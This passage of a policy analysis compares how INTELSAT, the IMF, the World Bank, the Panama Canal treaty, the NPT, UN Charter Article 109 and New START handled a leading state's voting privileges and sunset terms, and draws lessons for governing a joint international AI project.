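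Kuwait supported its case with estimates for 1970 that left out domestic traffic. The United States would have a 31.6% share if international use alone set the shares, and 19.6% under Kuwait's plan. Both are below one-third, so the United States would have lost its veto under a two-thirds rule even without a ceiling. The American proposal counted domestic use of the shared satellites, so the definition of use could determine whether the United States kept a blocking share.

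The members' final text, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), bases a member's investment share on all its use of the satellites, but excludes most domestic use when calculating votes. Domestic calls count toward votes only if they connect parts of a country separated by the high seas or foreign territory or, with the members' advance approval, areas cut off from each other by natural barriers. For example, a call from California to Hawaii would add to the American vote, but a call from California to New York would add only to the American investment share.

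The agreement also lowered the ceiling from 50% to 40%. It could not take effect without American consent. Two-thirds of the parties to the interim agreement had to join it, and those that joined had to hold at least two-thirds of the old quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so the other parties could not meet the quota requirement without it.

The agreement also had to enter into force within 18 months of opening for signature on 20 August 1971. Otherwise, the interim terms would have continued and the members would have had to start again. The agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline. A government that wanted to keep the old majority could have done so by waiting a little longer, so it is hard to argue that the rules forced the United States to give it up.

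### How a 40% member could lose a vote

The new governing body was a Board of about 20 governors, each casting the votes of one large investor or a group of smaller ones. If a governor's share of the votes exceeded 40%, the Board divided the excess equally among all the others. For example, if the United States accounted for 52% of the traffic that counted toward voting shares, on a Board of 21, each of the other 20 governors would receive 0.6 of its 12 surplus percentage points. A governor with 1% would rise to 1.6%, and one with 10% to 10.6%, so the smallest investors gained the most proportionally.

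As before, the Board tried to act unanimously. If it could not, Article IX of the 1971 agreement gave it two ways to pass a substantive decision:

- At least four governors voted for it, and together they had at least two-thirds of the votes.
- All the governors except three voted for it, however many votes they had.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could block a decision on the first route, but it could not block one on the second by itself. Under the second rule, 18 governors on a Board of 21 could pass a decision, so the United States needed three others to vote with it or abstain. If only two did, it lost, even if those two were the next-largest investors, with 10% and 5% of the votes, and the three governors together held 55%.

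Lowering the ceiling from 50% to 40% did not affect the American veto, since both figures are well above one-third. It only meant that the United States needed another 26.7 percentage points of the vote, instead of 16.7, to pass its own proposals under the first route. The more important change was the addition of the second route, which the 1967 proposal did not include and which ended the American veto.

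The United States still had considerable protection. It needed only three allies on a Board of about 20, which would usually include several of its friends, so the second route was useful mainly when the United States was almost isolated. The first route required four governors, which also protected the smaller members, because the United States and two large partners could not run the organisation alone even if they had two-thirds of the votes.

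The quorum rule followed the same pattern. A meeting was valid if a majority of governors attended and together held two-thirds of the votes, or if all but three governors attended, so the United States could not block a meeting by walking out.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | American proposal, 1967 | Final agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, falling to no less than 50.6% | By use, up to 50% | By use, up to 40% |
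| Votes the US needed from others to pass a major decision | 12.5 points, or 8.5 after some deadlocks | 16.7 points at the ceiling | 26.7 points at the ceiling, from at least three governors |
| Could the US block one alone? | Yes | Yes, with more than a third of the votes | No, it needed three other governors |
| Comsat as manager | For as long as the interim terms lasted | Until the members agreed to replace it | Until February 1979 |

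The two other main bodies, the Assembly of Parties (governments) and the Meeting of Signatories (investors), gave each member one vote and required two-thirds of those voting for substantive decisions. But the Board, which used weighted votes, controlled the budget, the contracts and the building of satellites, and so most of the money.

The Assembly also had to approve any amendment to the agreement. Members then had to ratify it, again by either two-thirds of the states holding two-thirds of the investment or 85% of the states regardless of investment. The United States therefore could not later remove the 40% ceiling without persuading most of the other governments.

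### A formula that ran by itself

The ceiling took effect once, in 1973, but the formula for shares continued to apply after that. On 1 March each year, INTELSAT recalculated every signatory's investment share from what that signatory had paid to use the satellites over the previous six months. Votes then changed automatically at the next Meeting of Signatories.

If traffic outside the United States grew faster than American traffic, the American share fell. The Kuwaiti estimate of 31.6% suggests how far it could fall. At that level the 40% ceiling would no longer matter. With 68.4% of the votes, slightly more than two-thirds, the other members could pass decisions by the first route without the United States, but only if nearly all of them agreed. A surge in American use would have raised the American vote, though never above 40%.

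The new measure was also hard to manipulate. A country that wanted more votes had to buy more satellite time, and INTELSAT already recorded those payments for billing.

At each recalculation of shares, members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell, based on a valuation of INTELSAT's assets. Comsat was therefore selling part of its investment as its votes declined. This probably made the reduction easier for the company to accept, although the treaty text does not show how much this mattered in the negotiations.

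There was one way to slow the process. A signatory whose share was about to rise could ask to stay at its old level, perhaps to avoid paying more, and others could take up the shares it turned down. If many poorer members did this, a rich member with declining use could keep more of the investment, and so more of the votes, than the basic formula gave it. Any such arrangement lasted only until the next annual recalculation.

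### Comsat's separate deadline

The interim terms gave the United States a second privilege by making an American company, Comsat, the system's manager. Comsat advised the committee on which satellites to build and which contractors to hire, and then signed the contracts. The other members could reject its recommendations on large contracts, but they depended on its engineers for information.

The 1971 agreement ended this role in stages. INTELSAT immediately appointed a Secretary General to handle its finances and administration. Comsat continued the technical work under a new contract, and the Secretary General had no authority to supervise it. A Director General had to take office by the end of 1976, and Comsat would then report to the Board through that official. The contract ended in February 1979, six years after the agreement entered into force.

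This was a true sunset clause, which the 1964 voting rules had lacked. The agreement fixed the end date, named the office that would take over, and set intermediate deadlines for a study, a report and a decision on the permanent structure. The treaty gave Comsat no right to renew the arrangement. Forethought confirms that the transition ran until 1979, so Comsat managed the system for about 15 years, including six after the United States lost its majority.

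The Director General had to contract out technical and operational work as far as practicable, so Comsat could still compete for some of its old business. It would do so as one contractor among others, though probably the most experienced.

### The end of the organisation

INTELSAT had a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade, so the American majority expired while the organisation was still valuable. According to Forethought, domestic satellite systems began to take business from INTELSAT in the 1970s, followed by regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The United States had opposed regional systems during the negotiations, but the 1971 agreement let members set them up after consulting INTELSAT, whose findings were recommendations.

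The members privatised INTELSAT in 2001. According to Forethought, they did so because rich countries no longer had much reason to support it. INTELSAT had to charge every country the same rate for the same service, so when competition pushed prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. The Cold War had also ended, so the United States had much less interest in using satellite links to win over developing countries.

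By then the voting rules had been in force for 28 years, far longer than the interim terms they replaced. The United States did not regain its majority in that time, which is some evidence that a leading state can accept a lasting reduction in its voting share. But the organisation was also becoming less important to the United States, which therefore had less reason to fight over votes.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

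The Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. States negotiating with a leader in AI could not count on this. In an intelligence explosion, the American lead might grow during the interim period, leaving other states with less bargaining power at the deadline than at the start. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away long-term influence if it expects its dominance to increase.

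Military uses would also be much harder to separate from a joint AI project than they were from INTELSAT, because an AI model that designs drugs and writes software may also be able to plan cyberattacks. Satellites mattered to the armed forces too, but governments could keep their most sensitive communications out of INTELSAT. The 1971 agreement barred INTELSAT from providing specialised services for military purposes, and its rules on separate satellite systems did not apply to satellites that members used solely for national security. The United States could therefore lose a vote on the Board without losing control of its military satellites.

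The stakes were also lower for INTELSAT than they are for AI. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at around $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. Higher stakes could make a deal easier, since even a small share of the benefits would be attractive to other states, but they also give the leader more to lose by giving up control.

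INTELSAT launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, both under the interim terms. During that period the United States secured the type of satellite it preferred, which stays above a fixed point on the equator and needs only simple ground stations. When the other members gained more votes in 1973, they could still choose the next generation of satellites, because satellites wear out and have to be replaced. The first decisions about how to build and use AGI might be much harder to revisit.

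INTELSAT's members were also mostly friendly to the United States. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a small rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The case shows a leader giving up votes to its allies and to countries it wanted to win over, but not to its main competitor.

The United States needed foreign radio frequencies and ground stations for its satellites, but not foreign technology. For advanced AI, it depends on chips from Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making them. Forethought thinks this gives allies more bargaining power than they had in the 1960s, though it might also slow the negotiations. It also says the dependence could fade if the United States develops its own industry or acquires enough chips. In that case, the partners' position would be strongest before they signed, unlike Europe's in 1964, which was weakest then. They would therefore do better to settle the later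 voting shares in the first treaty than to accept a promise to discuss them.

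## Why have IMF and World Bank reviews left the American veto in place?

IMF members must review their quotas, and with them their voting shares, at least every five years. But any change needs 85% of the votes, and the United States holds 16.49%, so it can block a change that would end its veto. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the United States also has an effective veto at the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution for development lending.

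The IMF updates its calculations every year, but unlike INTELSAT's, they change nothing unless the members agree to act on them.

### From the formula to a new quota

The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires a general review of quotas at least every five years. The Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, must conduct the review and propose an adjustment "if it deems it appropriate". It can therefore fulfil this duty without changing any quotas.

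A change in quotas has to pass through several steps:

1. IMF staff put recent economic data into the quota formula and calculate a share for each member.
2. The members negotiate over how far to follow the results.
3. The Board of Governors votes on a proposal, which needs 85% of all votes.
4. Each member consents in writing to its own new quota.
5. The new quotas take effect once members with a large enough combined share have consented. In the latest review, they need 85% of all quotas.

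The members agreed on the current formula in 2008. It gives gross domestic product (GDP) a weight of 50%, openness 30%, variability 15% and reserves 5%, according to Поглед.инфо's *Прагът от 15 процента*, a Bulgarian article sharply critical of US policy. The article argues that the openness measure favours small European countries, which do a lot of business across borders.

When a formula only guides a negotiation, odd results can last a long time. For example, Belgium has 1.35% of IMF quotas and Indonesia has 0.98%. Japan has 6.47%, slightly more than China's 6.40%.

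The formula is also hard to replace. *IMF Quota and Governance Publications*, the IMF's (2025) list of its papers, shows that members reviewed the formula between August 2011 and January 2013. They then reaffirmed the principles behind it, such as simplicity and results that most members can accept. Members have since agreed to develop a new formula, but the 2008 version is still in use.

### The last 1.5 percentage points

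The United States can veto only major policy decisions at the IMF, including changes to the quotas. Most everyday decisions, such as whether to lend to a particular country, need 50% of the votes, according to *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research office of the US Congress. The United States can neither pass nor block these decisions by itself.

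The United States is only about 1.5 percentage points above the blocking threshold. If every other member's votes rose by about 12% and the American votes stayed the same, the US share would fall to 15%, and the others could outvote it if they all agreed. (This figure and the others in this part are arithmetic from published quotas and assume that basic votes remain the same fraction of the total.)

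Removing the American veto would require only a small shift in IMF quotas. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that the latest review would raise total quotas from about 476 billion to 715 billion Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account. The American quota would rise by 50%, or SDR 41.5 billion. If it rose by 36% instead and other members took up the difference of about SDR 11 billion, which is less than 2% of the new total, the United States would lose its veto.

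However, the other members cannot make this change without American votes, and many may not want to. The American veto is the largest obstacle to a redistribution, but removing it would not guarantee one. Japan, Germany and France together hold 16.3% of the quotas and just over 15% of the votes, so they could also block a redistribution at their expense. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, attributes the lack of progress to the most powerful countries' unwillingness to give ground to others.

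Ending the American veto could also give China one. Поглед.инфо puts the US share of world output in 2025, adjusted for local prices, at 14.83% and China's at 19.61%. If quotas matched those shares, the United States would fall below the blocking threshold and China would rise well above it. Under an 85% rule, the veto may pass from a leading state to the one that overtakes it.

Поглед.инфо concludes that the United States would lose its veto if quotas followed the real weight of each economy, but this depends heavily on how one measures that weight. The current formula leans towards market exchange rates, which tend to favour rich countries because their prices are higher. Members could therefore choose a new formula that protects the American veto or one that ends it.

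The members could instead lower the threshold. At 80%, neither the United States nor China would have a blocking share on either set of figures. But according to Поглед.инфо, amending the Articles also takes 85% of the votes, so the United States could block that change too.

### Three reviews since 2010

The members have completed three general reviews since 2010, and the United States has kept its veto through all of them.

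| Review | Outcome | When the new quotas took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | Agreement in October 2010 to raise and realign quotas | From January 2016 |
| 15th | Closed in February 2020 without new quotas | Never |
| 16th | Agreement in December 2023 to raise all quotas by 50% | Not by mid-October 2026 |

The 14th review shows that the members can negotiate quickly. The IMF's list of papers includes one from March 2010 on options for realigning quota shares, and the members had the elements of an agreement by 31 October that year. Approval at home took much longer. The package included an amendment to the Articles to reform the Executive Board, the smaller body that handles daily business. Members could start paying for their new quotas only after that amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF's page on members' quotas and voting power.

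Members thus took more than five years to approve a deal they had negotiated in less than one. Forethought's plan allows five years for replacing its interim terms after AGI, so a delay that long would use up all of that time even if members agreed on a new treaty immediately.

The IMF staff paper *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015), dated 17 December, proposed giving members another six months to consent to their quota increases under the 14th review. It also extended the deadlines for two older rounds of increases, from the 11th review and a 2008 reform. A small member can delay its consent without holding up other members. By October 2025, two members had still not accepted their increases under the 14th review.

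The 15th review produced no quota increase for members to approve. Between October 2017 and April 2019, the Executive Board sent the governors four progress reports, and staff prepared a paper on realigning shares. The governors closed the review in February 2020.

In the 16th review, the members agreed to raise every quota by 50%. An equal percentage increase leaves all the shares as they were, so it gives the IMF more permanent money without touching the distribution of power. Members would in return provide less through the New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of credit lines that some of them extend to the IMF. (The Congressional Research Service describes the increase as a doubling, but the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) gives 50%.)

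### Why Congress can wait

By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented to the 16th review's quota increase, but the United States had not. China, Japan, Germany, India, Brazil and Russia had all agreed to pay more for the same share of the votes.

The increase needs consent from members with 85% of the quotas, and the United States holds about 17.4%. If every other member consented, the total would reach only 82.6%. Adding American consent would have taken the October total past 90%.

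Under US law, the government needs authorisation from Congress to consent to a change in the American quota, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Biden requested this authorisation in his budget for 2025 and President Trump in his for 2026, but Congress had not passed it by December 2025. The Trump administration asked again for 2027. The US Treasury's *Treasury International Programs* tells Congress that the change has no budget cost, because the government would exchange one monetary asset for another.

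The executive branch has therefore supported the reform under both parties, and the United States would not lose any votes under it. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* presents keeping the American veto as one of the reform's features. Congress still had not approved the reform almost three years after the governors did. A reform that removed the veto would be unlikely to pass more easily.

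In June 2026, a member of the House of Representatives tried to attach approval of the SDR 41.5 billion quota increase to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill, 2026) would have authorised the increase only to the extent that Congress provided the money in a separate spending law.

The House probably left this amendment out. The defence bill it passed contains nothing related to financial services, according to America's Credit Unions' *House clears FY27 NDAA, government funding through Dec. 4*. But that is a lobby group's summary for credit unions, and the IMF would not have been its main concern. The 2027 spending bills were also unfinished in early November, when the government was running on a temporary law that expires on 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

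IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva was optimistic in April 2026 that Congress would approve the increase that year, Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported. In mid-October, Treasury Secretary Bessent was still working to secure approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

The United States loses no voting share when Congress delays, because the 85% condition keeps every member's increase from taking effect until the United States agrees. Without that condition, each increase could take effect as soon as that member consented. If every other member consented and the United States did not, the US share would fall from 16.49% to under 12%, well below the blocking threshold, which would give Congress a strong reason to act.

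A joint AI project could use such a rule to prevent a leader's legislature from blocking a redistribution by doing nothing. The leader would probably ask for a condition like the IMF's, reasonably arguing that it should not lose influence because its legislature was too busy to act.

The deadline for consent puts no real pressure on Congress either, because the Executive Board can extend it by a simple majority of the votes cast, and the governors' resolution does not limit the number of extensions. The Board has repeatedly extended it by six months at a time. In May 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), the Board moved the deadline from 15 May to 15 November.

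The IMF has also protected itself from the financial effects of the delay. While it waits for the new quotas, it relies on loans from individual members. By October 2025, lenders accounting for 86% of these commitments had agreed to extend them, and the IMF considered itself adequately funded. Bessent was also satisfied with its resources a year later. Extending the loans is sensible because the IMF has to be ready for a financial crisis, but it removes one of the main reasons for Congress to hurry. The pressure may grow at the end of 2027, when most of the extended loans will expire if the new quotas are still not in effect.

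### The Diriyah principles and the 17th review

The next attempt to redistribute votes will be the 17th review. In April 2026 the members agreed on some ground rules for it, which the IMF (2026) published as the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*. The IMF's ministerial advisory committee endorsed them as a "milestone" for the reform of the institution, according to an IMF (2026) statement published on 17 April.

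The principles say that quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy. But they also say that reform should be "gradual" and "widely acceptable", protect the shares of the poorest members, and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. Formulas should guide the result, along with any other considerations that members find relevant.

The text does not define "excessive change". Suppose the members decided that no share should move by more than two percentage points in one review. On the output figures above, China's quota share would have to rise by about 13 points to match its economy. That would take seven reviews, or up to 35 years, during which its economic weight might change again. The United States could lose its veto in the first review, because its share has to fall by only 1.5 points. A limit on change would therefore delay China's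 full increase much more than the end of the American veto, unless the members counted the loss of a veto as excessive in itself.

The principles also call on all members to implement completed reforms "in a timely manner". This applies to the 16th review, but a member that doesn't comply faces no penalty. The principles leave target shares and dates to later negotiations.

The members want different things from those negotiations. Fernando Haddad, then Brazil's finance minister, called in October 2025 for "concrete progress" in the 17th review. His government wants votes redistributed, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos*, but the members cannot move on until they finish the 16th review. Congress is delaying the negotiation over votes because it has not approved the 16th review's reform, which does not change them.

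At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, called for firm deadlines and an immediate revision of the quota formula, according to Поглед.инфо. Bessent told the same meetings that any realignment should be based on a new formula and reflect members' positions in the world economy. Both governments want to change the formula, but each presumably has in mind a version that would favour its own economy, and the old shares remain until they agree on one.

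The 17th review is due by December 2028, counting the five-year rule from the end of the 16th. The members could meet that deadline and still leave the shares unchanged, as they did in the 15th.

Some members of Congress want to make quota increases for rivals even harder. The Exchange Rate Accountability Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would require a Treasury report before the United States considered a quota increase for any of the ten largest shareholders, which include China. The Treasury would have to oppose the increase if the country fell short on matters such as openness about its exchange rate, unless the president waived the rule, according to Congress.wiki's *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026*.

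Hill's amendment included a similar measure on the renminbi, China's currency, which is one of five that determine the value of the SDR. The measure would have required the United States to oppose a larger weight for the renminbi unless China met several conditions, and this requirement would have expired after ten years. American legislators are evidently willing to use sunset clauses on IMF matters, though this one would have put a time limit on a restriction on China rather than on an American privilege.

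### Buying shares at the World Bank

World Bank members get most of their votes from the shares they own, so when the Bank sells new shares to its members in a capital increase, any member that does not take part ends up with a smaller share of the votes. In an IMF review, by contrast, a member with a blocking share can keep its position by doing nothing.

The US Treasury uses this argument in its budget request to persuade Congress, writing that meeting the country's financial commitments to the IMF, the World Bank and similar institutions "preserves and protects U.S. voting power". In the budget for 2025, Congress provided $206.5 million, the last payment for the shares that the United States agreed to buy in the World Bank's 2018 capital increase. The United States took about seven years to finish paying, but it is still the largest shareholder.

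The threat of dilution therefore gives the leader a reason to contribute but does not necessarily reduce its votes. The same would be true in an AI project that sold equity in stages. A rich leader that wanted to keep its veto could buy its proportional share of each new issue, so the other members would get more money without gaining any control.

The United States has used its influence at the World Bank to press for limits on lending to China, its main competitor. Bessent has urged the Bank to stop lending to countries that have long been rich enough to do without its loans, and in October 2026 he called the planned end of lending to China "an important milestone". Being able to get results like this gives the United States a reason to keep its voting power even when it is not using its veto.

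### The case for leaving the veto in place

The IMF's record looks better to those who care less about the veto. Other countries have slowly gained influence, although the United States has kept the power to block major changes. Members designed the 14th review to raise quotas and realign quota shares, and it took effect. China now has the third-largest quota, just behind Japan's, and is one of five members that appoint their own executive directors.

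A secure veto may also help to keep the largest contributor in the IMF. The United States provides 14.5% of the money available for the IMF's main lending operations, about $188 billion in quota and credit lines. It could leave by giving written notice, and the Congressional Research Service noted that a US government review of membership in international organisations might include the IMF. If other members could outvote the United States on its own quota, it might decide that the money was no longer worth committing.

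Nobody can test this claim directly, because the United States has had a veto for as long as it has been an IMF member. The Bretton Woods Committee's appeal to Congress suggests that the IMF's supporters think the veto helps them win votes there, but this is weaker evidence than a credible threat to leave would be. INTELSAT is evidence against the claim, since the United States lost its veto there in 1973 and remained a member until privatisation in 2001. However, the United States had much less at stake in satellites than in the world's financial system, and AI may be more like the financial system.

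The other members also have reason to be patient. The IMF has $1.3 trillion in resources, and they can approve most of its loans over American objections if enough of them vote together. China and Brazil both want more votes, but both consented to the 16th review. At least for now, they seem to prefer a well-funded IMF with an American veto to a long fight that might leave it with less money. States that joined an AI project on similar terms might make the same choice at every review, each time for good reasons, so that the leader's veto never ended.

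## What happens when a treaty gives privileges an end date?

IMF members have a deadline for reviewing the American veto but none for ending it. Four other treaties put a date on a strong state's position, but they differed in what would happen if nobody acted, and their results were very different. The United States handed over the Panama Canal on the date a treaty had set 22 years earlier. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which favoured five nuclear powers, made it permanent after its initial 25-year term. UN members never held the conference that could have reconsidered the Security Council veto. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and no new treaty replaced it.

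### Panama: the privilege ends and control changes hands

The United States had controlled the Panama Canal and the land on either side of it since 1904. In September 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed the *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977*, which took effect on 1 October 1979 and ended at noon on 31 December 1999. While the treaty was in force, an American government agency, the Panama Canal Commission, ran the canal under a board of nine. Five members had to be Americans, and the other four were Panamanians whom Panama proposed and the United States appointed.

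The Americans held a five-to-four majority for the treaty's full term, according to the reference site Country Studies, so they could win every vote if they voted together. The U.S. Code's *Supervisory Board* (2020) provision also required one of the nine members to be a Defense Department officer.

The voting privilege therefore never shrank, and it ended all at once. What shrank by stages was American control of the territory and the work:

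- By April 1982, after a transition of 30 months, American police and courts had to stop operating in the former Canal Zone.
- Within five years, the Commission had to cut the number of Americans it had taken over from the old canal company to at least 20% below the company's American workforce.
- On 1 January 1990, a Panamanian had to replace the American administrator, and an American would become the deputy.
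- At the end of 1999, Panama would receive the whole canal, in working order and free of debt.

Nobody had to certify that Panama was ready before the last step took effect. The United States had to train Panamanians and prefer qualified ones when hiring, so it could not easily claim in 1999 that Panama had nobody who could run the locks. Until then, Panama received 30 cents for each ton of shipping, adjusted for inflation, plus at least $10 million a year.

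The promise survived some serious tests. The US Senate approved the treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty but kept to it through his eight years as president. In December 1989, 12 days before the change of administrator, American troops invaded Panama and overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega. A Panamanian still took over as administrator on 1 January, although by then the United States was dealing with a friendlier government. The Senate had to approve the handover only once, more than 20 years in advance, and after that its opponents needed the votes to stop it.

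The United States kept one right with no end date. A companion agreement, the *Treaty concerning the Permanent Neutrality and Operation of the Panama Canal* (1977), declares the canal permanently neutral and open to the ships of all nations. The Heritage Foundation's *Panama* pointed out that only this treaty would outlast 1999. The Senate attached a condition that lets the United States use force to reopen the canal if anyone closes it.

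In his inaugural address in January 2025, President Trump claimed that China was operating the canal and said "we're taking it back". In March he told Congress that his administration would reclaim it. Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, answered that the canal was Panamanian and would stay so. An American president can evidently regret a handover 25 years later, but reversing it would mean taking territory from another state, which is far harder than putting off a vote.

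### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: the members choose a new term

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons, though they promise to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 had no time limit. Several non-nuclear states did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently until they had seen how the treaty worked, and the final text set an initial term of 25 years. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, so the term ended in 1995.

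At that point, Article X required a conference to decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Ending the treaty was not an option, and the article did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority.

In May 1995 the members extended the NPT indefinitely, without a formal vote. In return, the non-nuclear states got an agreement to review the treaty more thoroughly every five years. The members also adopted a list of disarmament aims, including a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996 and early talks on a treaty to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons. The final concession was a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which mattered to Arab states because Israel had never joined the NPT.

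These were mostly promises with no penalty for breaking them. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. There is still no treaty on nuclear material and no Middle East zone. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposed conference on the zone. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

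The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail. It ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

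That dispute was the immediate cause, but the draft offered the non-nuclear states little anyway. It would have reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Inter Press Service reported that the final version had weakened much of the language on what the nuclear states must do. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for resisting serious disarmament talks.

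When a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails, the treaty continues and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. If the members had chosen another 25-year term in 1995 instead of extending the treaty indefinitely, the five would have needed a further extension in 2020. With five-year terms, they would have needed six extensions by 2025.

The non-nuclear states lost less than it may seem, though. Most of them rely on the treaty to keep their neighbours from building weapons, so letting it lapse would have hurt them too. The deadline also had little visible effect while it was far away, since the world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing until the mid-1980s. The stock has fallen steeply since, but mainly because of decisions and agreements that the United States and Russia made between themselves. The non-nuclear states had the most leverage in the months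 before the deadline, and they exchanged it for promises that the nuclear states could leave unfulfilled.

Each NPT member had one vote on extending the treaty, so the five nuclear-weapon states had to win over many other states. In an institution with weighted votes, a leading state with a large share of the votes would need much less help to make its own temporary privileges permanent.

### Article 109: the old rules continue

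Many countries at the 1945 San Francisco conference, which founded the United Nations, opposed giving five permanent members of the Security Council a veto. As a concession to them, the drafters included ways to review the UN Charter, according to the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years*. The smaller states had been assured that they could revisit the arrangement in light of experience. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* reports that they had the compromise written into the Charter as Article 109 because they did not want to rely on the great powers' word.

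Calling a conference to review the UN Charter normally takes two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council. But if no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, a proposal to hold one went onto that session's agenda automatically. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could then approve it, as a 1955 U.S. State Department *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* explains.

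The Charter guaranteed only a vote, under an easier rule, on whether to hold a conference. Supporters of a review often overstate this as a promise to hold the conference within ten years.

The permanent members could not veto the decision to hold a conference, but in 1955 the elected members needed at least one of them to support it. The Council then had 11 members, only six of them elected, and the decision required seven votes. Today it requires nine votes and the Council has ten elected members, so they could approve a conference without any permanent member, provided that 129 of the 193 states in the Assembly agreed.

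The State Department expected outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but noted reservations among Commonwealth, West European, Scandinavian and neutralist members. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Iraq supported the conference and wanted at least a definition of the veto, such as whether a permanent member that abstains has used it. Several members, especially the Scandinavians, preferred to wait for a better political climate. The Assembly decided in principle to hold the conference but put off the date for at least two years.

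The UN General Assembly has never set a date for a conference to review the Charter. In 1975 it created a special committee to examine proposals about the Charter and report each year, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page. A committee gives dissatisfied states somewhere to take their proposals, but also makes it easier to do without a conference.

Cold War politics explain the delay in 1955 better than they explain the decades since. A more lasting reason is the ratification rule in the second paragraph of Article 109, which the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* reprints. Two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify any change to the Charter. Sharei, writing for a federation that campaigns for a democratic world government, calls this the biggest obstacle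 to any amendment, particularly one that would dilute the veto.

Smaller states would therefore have to organise a worldwide conference knowing that any one of the Security Council's five permanent members could block the result by refusing to ratify it. The five have accepted changes that left their veto alone, such as the enlargement of the Council in 1965. The Global Governance Forum's *Reinventing the United Nations* argues that a conference would still be worth holding, because states could negotiate proposals there and institutions sometimes change by unexpected political routes. Even so, the permanent members can keep the veto by doing nothing, much as the United States can at the IMF. INTELSAT's interim terms also continued by default, yet the United States agreed to replace them, so change is possible under such a default if the state that holds the privilege agrees to it.

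### New START: everything ends

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) treated the United States and Russia equally, limiting each to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. By default, all obligations under the treaty ended when its term did.

The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments could extend it for up to five more. They used all five in 2021, so the treaty allowed no further extension. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently did not reply to the offer before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

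New START expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump had said in January, "If it expires, it expires" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). On the day it expired, he called for experts to work on a new and better treaty.

No binding agreement has replaced New START. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking and develop a successor, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), published the same month, found no active negotiations. Russia said on about 11 February that it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Wolf (2026), in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*. There are no inspections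 to verify this.

An earlier expiry did much less damage. START I, signed in 1991, expired in December 2009, and New START took effect 14 months later. The two governments had nearly finished negotiating the new treaty when the old one expired, and they signed it in April 2010. A looser agreement from 2002 also stayed in force during the gap, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* shows. In 2026 they had neither a draft treaty nor an older one to fall back on.

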